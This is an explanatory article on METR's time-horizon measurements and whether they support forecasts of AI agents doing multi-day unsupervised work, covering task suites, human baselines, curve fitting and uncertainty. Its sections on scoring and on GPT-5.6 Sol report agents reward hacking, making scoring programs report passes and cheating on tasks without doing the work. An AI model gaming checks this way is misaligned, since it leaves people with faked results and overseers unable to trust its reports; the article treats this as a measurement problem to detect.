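# Forecasting multi-day unsupervised AI agent work from the growth of task time horizons

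## The forecast and the steps it depends on

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take many steps toward a goal before returning a result. Researchers, investors and journalists now regularly forecast when agents will do several days' worth of work unsupervised, and many of those forecasts rely on one trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds out how long a task agents can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seems to have sped up since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet The Information that the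 best models now finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At face value, agents already do multi-day work on METR's tasks. The forecast depends on a further inference, from performance on those tasks to whether anyone should leave an agent alone with a week of real work.

METR calls this length the time horizon. It is the time a person needs for tasks at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate. In one task, the solver works out from a few examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then writes a short program to do it. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of 56 minutes should succeed about half the time at tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times in five, is shorter. For comparison, looking up a simple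 fact on Wikipedia takes a person a minute, and speeding up a financial trading simulation thirtyfold takes eight hours.

The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best available agents to double. A check-in is any point during a task when a person reviews, corrects or redirects the agent.

### Two meanings of "working for days"

"Multi-day unsupervised work" can mean work that would take a person days, or work during which the agent itself runs for days without a check-in. METR measures only the first. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

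An agent that works four times as fast as a person would need four hours for a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days. It would complete multi-day work with no check-in, but it would have been left alone for less than a day. An agent could also run for a week on something a person would do in an afternoon, because it is waiting for a slow computation or repeating the same failed fix.

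People often confuse the two. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, describes METR's chart as a record of how long AI can "stay on task" and extends it from an hour to a day, two days and a week. A reader would think METR had watched agents work for an hour before they lost track of the task.

The volume of work doesn't count either. METR treats a task as one connected piece of work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent can work through a backlog of small tickets all weekend without showing a long time horizon.

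Time horizons are measured in working hours, so a 24-hour horizon corresponds to three working days. METR's month is 167 hours, one twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Kwa and colleagues chose this definition because people cannot work around the clock.

| Amount of human work | Working hours | Doublings needed from a one-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 8 | 3 |
| Two days (the lower limit of multi-day work) | 16 | 4 |
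| One week | 40 | 5.3 |
| One month | 167 | 7.4 |
| One year | 2,000 | 11 |

### Why a benchmark trend might predict anything

Most AI benchmarks are useless for long-range forecasting. Models go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and the harder test that replaces it has its own scale, so the scores don't form a long-term trend to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast future models' scores on benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, because those benchmarks don't exist yet.

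Measuring tasks by human time avoids this problem, because any task that people can finish has a duration. Kwa and colleagues could therefore put one-second multiple-choice questions and 30-hour programming projects on the same axis, and compare models that no single earlier test could have covered. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists later horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, such values fall close to a straight line. The trend resembles Moore's Law, the observation about the density of components on computer chips, which held for decades without anyone deriving it from first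 principles.

Because the trend is steep, large errors in the measured horizons also shift the forecast dates relatively little. If every horizon that METR reports were ten times too long, the true values would lag the reported ones by about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the original seven-month pace and about one year at the recent pace. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about any one model's capability and still be roughly right about the decade. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January note on the method's limits for METR (2026) that what mattered most were the slope of the long-run trend and the date at which it reaches one month of work, rather than the horizon of any particular model.

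This only helps if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If METR overestimates the length of long tasks more than short ones, the line will be too steep, and extending it will produce a larger error each year. According to the January note, this is a serious concern because most of the longer tasks rely on estimates instead of human baselines, which are measured times from people who completed the tasks. A consistent bias in those estimates could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

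### The chain of inference

Five steps lead from timed tasks to agents that work for days unsupervised.

1. METR gives agents tasks with known or estimated human times and records which ones they complete. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so they may be a poor sample of the work that people want to hand over.
2. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and reads the horizon off the curve. The fit becomes unreliable when the agent passes nearly everything, since METR then has too few failures to show where its limit lies.
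3. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and draws a line through the leading models. There are not many of these, and the slope depends on which years go into the line.
4. Forecasters extend the line into the future. Whatever produced the growth so far, such as ever larger amounts of computing power, could run short, and automated AI research could also make the growth faster.
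5. Readers take the extended horizon as the amount of work that an agent will do without supervision. This fails if a 50% success rate is too low to rely on, if real assignments are harder than test tasks of the same length, or if the people who normally check the work contribute more than a final yes or no.

The second step has already run into problems. According to a February progress report by METR (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so they provide little support for a forecast about work lasting days. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than a week and a half. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models but barely affected those of older ones. The correction lowered some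 of the recent values by up to 20%, which would shift a forecast date by only a few weeks at the recent pace of progress. The confidence interval is a bigger problem because its two ends are almost four doublings apart.

The fifth step is probably the weakest, and more data of the same kind would do little to strengthen it. In METR's test runs, an agent works alone from start to finish, but METR also writes the tasks with complete instructions and clear success criteria so that nobody needs to check in. Successes therefore don't show whether the agent copes well without supervision or the task didn't require any. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because it had no tasks with back-and-forth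 between agent and human. It also rejects the simplest version of the fifth step, that people can delegate all tasks shorter than an AI's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

Evidence from real assignments supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents working unaided succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates are far below what a benchmark horizon of about a week would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that people who extend METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real work that agents can do, and he argues that the gap is widening. He has a point about agents' current abilities, though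 OpenAI's human times and success rates are both estimates, and its tasks differ in kind from METR's. OpenAI's two success rates had also risen quickly since March, when they were 23% and 13%.

### Where the forecast came from

The idea of grading AI by human working time is older than METR's measurements and the chart based on them. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 described a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. They trace similar concepts to 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

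"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" appeared in March 2025. Its best-known claim, made in the abstract, is that if the results generalise to real-world software tasks, the trend implies that within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The paper chose a month partly because of Ngo's argument that a one-month AGI could found startups and make scientific discoveries (AGI is AI that can do most of what a skilled person can), and partly because new employees start to produce value after about a month, once they have learned their way around. Its central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The paper described this as a forecast about software tasks, not about AGI. Yet its chart caption also predicted that in under a decade agents would "independently" complete software tasks that take people days or weeks, so the paper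 itself moved from task length to independence.

METR released a shorter public version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), on 19 March. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that by May the chart had reached the Financial Times and people on social media were promising that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. He thought the technical paper was mostly careful, but blamed METR's blog and tweets for dropping its qualifications. That seems a little harsh on the blog, where METR wrote that agents could not reliably handle even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

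Forecasters quickly began using the chart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this assessment in *Against the METR graph*, but argues that the test provides almost no basis for such extrapolation. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science. Benjamin Todd grants that current AI is very bad at the ill-defined, high-context projects that make up real jobs, but argues from the horizon graph, more openly than most, that this is about to change.

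An April 2026 New York Times feature, carried by The Indian Express, described OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals for the highest time-horizon score, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the trend. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in the feature that her team had not expected so clear a trend. Each new result had become news. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction to the February results as a turn from "feverish to panicked". In May, a 16-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused more alarm, and Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

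METR's staff have worked hard to temper this excitement. Sydney Von Arx of METR complained to MIT Technology Review that the public overinterprets the chart in several ways, a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson repeats. METR has also kept revising the test. It enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026), and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the changes as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in which success is a matter of judgment. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

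## How a time horizon is measured

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest came from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single steps that a software developer might take during routine work, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Each takes a person one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023, which could complete few tasks that take people longer, on the same scale as later models.

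HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One of the hardest, which Lee describes, is to fix a four-wheeled robot's control software so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and METR rates each of the seven at eight hours.

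### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People nearly always completed the SWAA tasks, but on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

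The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes 40 minutes and the other 90, the task counts as 60 minutes long, whereas an ordinary average would give 65. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because a person who takes three times as long as usual raises it by the same factor as a person who takes a third as long lowers it.

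METR leaves out people's failed attempts because they don't show how long the task would have taken. Someone who gives up after six hours might have needed seven hours or seventy. But slow workers are probably more likely to give up, so the remaining times may be shorter than a typical person would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. On this point, then, METR's method makes agents look weaker than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the measured times for long tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

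When nobody has completed a task, either because nobody tried or because everyone failed, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. In TH1, this applied to 21 HCAST tasks. In its March analysis, METR checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. For a single timed attempt, the factor was about three. A task that METR estimated at four hours could therefore plausibly take one hour or 16.

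### Running and scoring the agents

Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then has the agent attempt each task in the main set, now six separate times (Kwa and colleagues used eight attempts). Each attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. The process takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because the testing software breaks or a task needs repair.

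The testing software somewhat affects the result. For the January 2026 update, METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On identical tasks, the measured horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly differently, and both did better under Vivaria. Much of the difference for the other models was probably random variation between runs.

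A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail, with no credit for partial success. When the score is a number, such as how fast a piece of code runs, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On HCAST tasks, this is the target that the human workers were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Agents can sometimes make the scoring program report a pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

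### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks with their human times and the agent's success rate on each. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to them:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The agent's 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The agent's slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, since each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β. The curve of p against the logarithm of t falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.

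Suppose that an agent attempts four tasks eight times each, with these results:

| Human time for the task | Successful attempts | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 of 8 | 25% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0 of 8 | 0% | 2% |

To fit the curve, a computer finds the values of h and β that make these passes and failures most probable. Here h is two hours and β is about 1.98, so the agent has a 50% horizon of two hours even though no task in the set takes two hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about one hour.

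With real data, METR also weights the tasks, because many of them are similar. It groups them into about 80 families of up to 20 tasks each and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Failures on easy tasks can have a large effect on the curve. In the example, the curve gives the agent only about one chance in 13,000 of failing a one-minute task. Real agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and each such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting procedure produces a flatter one. For a strong agent, which passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine,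 while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

METR also tried other curves on the same model. Among the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. To compare the curves, METR held out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the agent's results on it. A version that gave all models the same slope predicted best, which suggests that the separate slopes mostly add noise. This is a problem for anyone who relies on 80% horizons, because they depend on the slope.

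All of METR's logistic versions assume that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as the logarithm of human time increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this easier range. Recent models are well past it, so the straight line on METR's chart may overstate progress in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2026.

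### What the confidence interval covers

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping, or resampling its own data. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the suite contains. It then samples tasks within those families, and recorded attempts at each task, in the same way, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

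The interval shows roughly how much the result could have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. Repeating the attempts would not narrow it much, because agents are fairly consistent on any one task. When METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks 90 minutes to three hours long and failed every time on another third.

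The agents are all tested on largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

METR's interval does not account for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis included the uncertainty about each task's length, which widened the intervals by only 14%. This assumes that the errors differ from task to task, and errors in the same direction would affect the results more. In its March analysis, METR warned that the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since noise tends to exaggerate the most extreme measurements. When METR capped every task at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. In a second test, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to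 zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

### A larger suite and a corrected curve

TH1.1 is the enlarged task suite of January 2026. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated length of 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and estimated the length of the rest.

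METR then measured 14 models again. The table gives some of their 50% horizons in minutes, with the intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

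The longer tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, as METR wanted, with the upper end falling from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times. But the new suite also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by more than half, although the model had not changed, and lowered the estimates for older models. Together these shifts cut the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, which it had chosen without a rigid rule. The change is within the statistical uncertainty for an entirely new suite, but it is uncomfortably large for two suites that share most of their tasks.

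In March 2026, METR corrected how it fitted the curve. Its software had been applying regularization, a common precaution against extreme values, by subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of β. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Like the failures on trivial tasks, this raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it lowered some recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell less, from 5.3 hours in January to about 4.9 in the data that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's website in October, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

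### Running out of hard tasks

The method needs tasks that the agent fails. If the agent in the worked example had passed all 32 attempts, there would be no best estimate of its horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit the data better. A horizon of 100 hours would fit better than one of 50, and one of 1,000 would fit better still.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close enough to this point in February 2026 to show the effect. METR's corrected estimate of its 50% horizon is 11 hours and 59 minutes, but the interval extends up to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. This happens because some of the random resamples leave out most of the tasks that the model failed. The curve is then still above 50% at 30 hours, and the suite has no longer tasks that could bring it down.

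Here, a single task can change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. METR saw this effect when it checked whether models did better on the 34 public tasks, which might have ended up in training data. Without them, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to seven hours and 11 minutes. The five RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the difference. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected how much a few tasks can move the result. That seems right, because Opus 4.6 also did well on other problems of the same type.

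In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. METR could therefore use the suite to show that a model had reached the threshold for multi-day work, but not to measure how far past it the model was.

### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem with the next frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was cheating. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. For its tests, METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

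METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This gave GPT-5.6 a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years), according to Research & Development World. It also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

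The rules also measure different things. An agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. The usual rule is the most relevant to someone who plans to leave an agent alone, because a person who comes back after two days to a faked result has lost two days, and perhaps more if nobody notices. But under that rule, the 11.3-hour figure measures both ability and honesty, so a later model could gain a longer horizon just by cheating less.

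### The longer tasks of TH2

By early 2026 METR knew it had to build new, longer tasks. Timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human workers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. If people failed as often as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, each usable completion time would cost about twice that. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

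A suite with much longer tasks therefore has to rely even more on estimated lengths, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the tasks that METR added for TH2 in November as estimates. For untimed tasks in the earlier suites, METR used an expert's or researcher's estimate, or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. If the TH2 estimates are about as accurate as those METR tested in March, a task rated at 40 hours would most likely take between 10 and 160 hours. Estimates may well be less accurate for longer tasks, because fewer people have done anything comparable from start to finish.

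The one-week horizon, which Faisal attributes to models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from TH2. TH1.1 could not have produced a reliable figure of this size, because its longest task takes 30 hours and its measurements are unreliable beyond 16 hours. The new figure is hard to compare directly with the old ones, because a change of suite can itself change the measured horizon. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and TH2 differs from TH1.1 in the kind of task as well as the length. Part of the increase from "at least 16 hours" in May to about 40 hours in November could therefore come from the change of tasks. Estimating how much requires results from models that METR has measured on both suites.

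Adding longer tasks removes the ceiling, but it can't correct an error that shifts all the human times in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, or from about two working days to more than two working weeks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty of measuring horizons in their report on the update, whose title ends "getting harder to measure".

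## Human time, calendar time and agent running time

A 16-hour time horizon refers to two eight-hour days of work by a person METR hired to do only one task. The same task may take more or less time in a real job, and the time an agent runs to complete it differs from both.

Suppose an online shop wants its payment software to handle refunds. An outside contractor with clear instructions finishes the job in 16 hours, so METR would call it a 16-hour task. The shop's own developer knows the software and needs ten hours, but meetings leave her only about five hours a day for it. She also waits a day for the finance department to decide how refunds on gift cards should work, and another day for a colleague to review her code. An agent works four times as fast as the contractor but needs the same answer from finance and the same review.

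| | Outside contractor, timed | Shop's own developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent working | 16 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Waiting for the finance department | None | 1 day | 1 day |
| Waiting for review | None | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total in eight-hour working days | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

These invented numbers illustrate how much the three times can differ. The agent does the work in less than half the developer's time but delivers it only a day and a half sooner. If it keeps running while it waits, its log will record a run of more than two days for four hours of work.

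### Whose hours METR counts

People differ a lot in how quickly they work. David Rein of METR gives the example of a short script to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes to write and a more junior one 15 to 30 (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, AXRP podcast interview, September 2025). METR tries to time people who would plausibly do such a task in their jobs, because a random person's time would be little help in judging what work an AI could take over.

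The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were still low-context workers, meaning skilled people who had not worked on the project before. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

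METR also discarded HCAST attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. Those baselines therefore measure unaided human work, and a developer who now uses an AI assistant might need less time for the same task. (People attempting the RE-Bench tasks could use AI tools.)

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

To see how much familiarity with a codebase matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its code repositories, all real work its staff had needed to do, and split one of them in two. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave issues to its outside contractors. The maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they could accept the solution as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

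METR obtained both times for only four of the six resulting tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Slowdown | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a chart script that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16x | 76 min |
| Correct the weighting in a resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | About 5.5x | 93 min |
| One half of the split issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14x | 64 min |
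| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6x | 88 min |

METR ran three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same issues. Their success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted and were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. Adding comments to ten files was among the quickest jobs for a maintainer, but the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. One contractor had to ask about DVC, a program for managing data.

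This biases the forecast towards dates that are too early. Most people judge a task's length by how long it takes them or their colleagues, who already know the project. If the slowdown of 5.5 to 18.6 times also applied to longer tasks, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing jobs that take the maintainers between 50 minutes and three hours. Agents would need another 2.5 to 4.2 doublings to reach two days of maintainers' work, which would take nine to 15 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

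But four tasks are too few to show that contractors would be slower by the same factor on longer work. The last column of the table shows that they needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every task, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. Perhaps they spent about 80 minutes getting familiar with the code. If so, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer more than 14, and the correction to a multi-day forecast would be small.

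Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues rated at under 15 minutes, but between two and three hours on two issues rated at one to four hours. This is also a very small sample, and it compares timed work with estimates. Still, much of the extra time needed by someone new to a codebase seems not to depend on the length of the task.

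The problem could still matter for multi-day work. A maintainer who remembers why an earlier attempt failed could save days on a long project. METR has no contractor time for the longest of the six tasks, which took a maintainer almost four hours. Kwa and colleagues note that METR's main tasks require little context by design, so the slowdown on repository issues probably overstates the effect on METR's usual baselines. The slowdown is most relevant to someone who wants to give an agent a job from an existing project.

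### Waiting, meetings and review

METR's timed tasks are self-contained and require no coordination with colleagues, so they leave out most of what separates working hours from calendar time. Lee writes that in real workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals change while people work. A developer may spend a week on a job that a contractor could do in two days if every decision had already been made. Someone who judges task length by calendar time will therefore set the bar for agents too high, the opposite of the error that familiarity causes.

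Exploratory work is harder to assign a length, because the length depends on whether someone has already chosen the idea when timing starts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each one-percent gain in speed, though METR considers the number very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work. Finding a one-percent improvement is therefore a two-day task for them, but carrying out a known one may take only a few hours.

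METR gave six models the broader job, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, which would correspond to 16 and 24 hours of human work at the volunteers' average rate. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. These runs are closer to real multi-day research than most of METR's timed tasks. But the human hours come from recollections and estimates of other people's projects, and the agents started from code that the volunteers had already optimised heavily.

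Reviewing an agent's work takes human time after the agent finishes. In METR's repository experiment, a maintainer needed an average of 3.5 minutes to grade one attempt, and a contractor needed eight. If an agent succeeds half the time, maintainers spend about seven minutes on review for each success, so they could do a five-minute fix faster themselves. Delegation makes much more sense for a task that would take them two days, unless checking each result also takes most of a day.

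According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, coding agents at OpenAI have reduced some work on experimental tools from several days to one. These figures measure calendar time for people working with agents, so they don't show that an agent did several days' work alone. TechRadar also reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

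### Witkin's case against the human times

Witkin considers the human times so flawed that nobody should draw conclusions from METR's chart. METR recruited its 140 HCAST workers mainly through its employees' professional networks. They made 563 attempts, or about four each. Witkin infers that a typical task had around three successful attempts, often by people who had also done other tasks in the set. In his view, METR cannot describe times from such a small, unrepresentative group as the time "humans" need.

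He also objects that the workers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slower worker could earn more. One bonus rewarded any successful attempt. Another went only to the fastest person on a task and equalled the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it.

On a task that takes people four hours on average, a worker paid $75 an hour earns $150 more by spending five hours instead of three. The fastest person gets a $300 bonus, but with three people on the task, an average worker has only a one-in-three chance of getting it. Going slowly therefore pays better, as Witkin says, as long as the worker has no other paid work to move on to. Someone who could start another METR task would earn the same hourly pay and have a chance at more bonuses. Kwa and colleagues in fact report that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and switch to tasks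 where they expected to earn more. METR also recorded contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating. The hourly pay may well have inflated some of the recorded times, but it's hard to tell by how much.

Witkin thinks the comparison with maintainers makes it almost certain that the baselines are inflated. If an AI completes a task that takes METR's workers five hours and an engineer with the right expertise one hour, calling it a five-hour task misleads employers about how much of that engineer's work the AI can replace. This warning is fair, but the five-hour figure isn't false, because it describes how long the task takes a person new to the project, and an agent starting a task is usually new to the project too.

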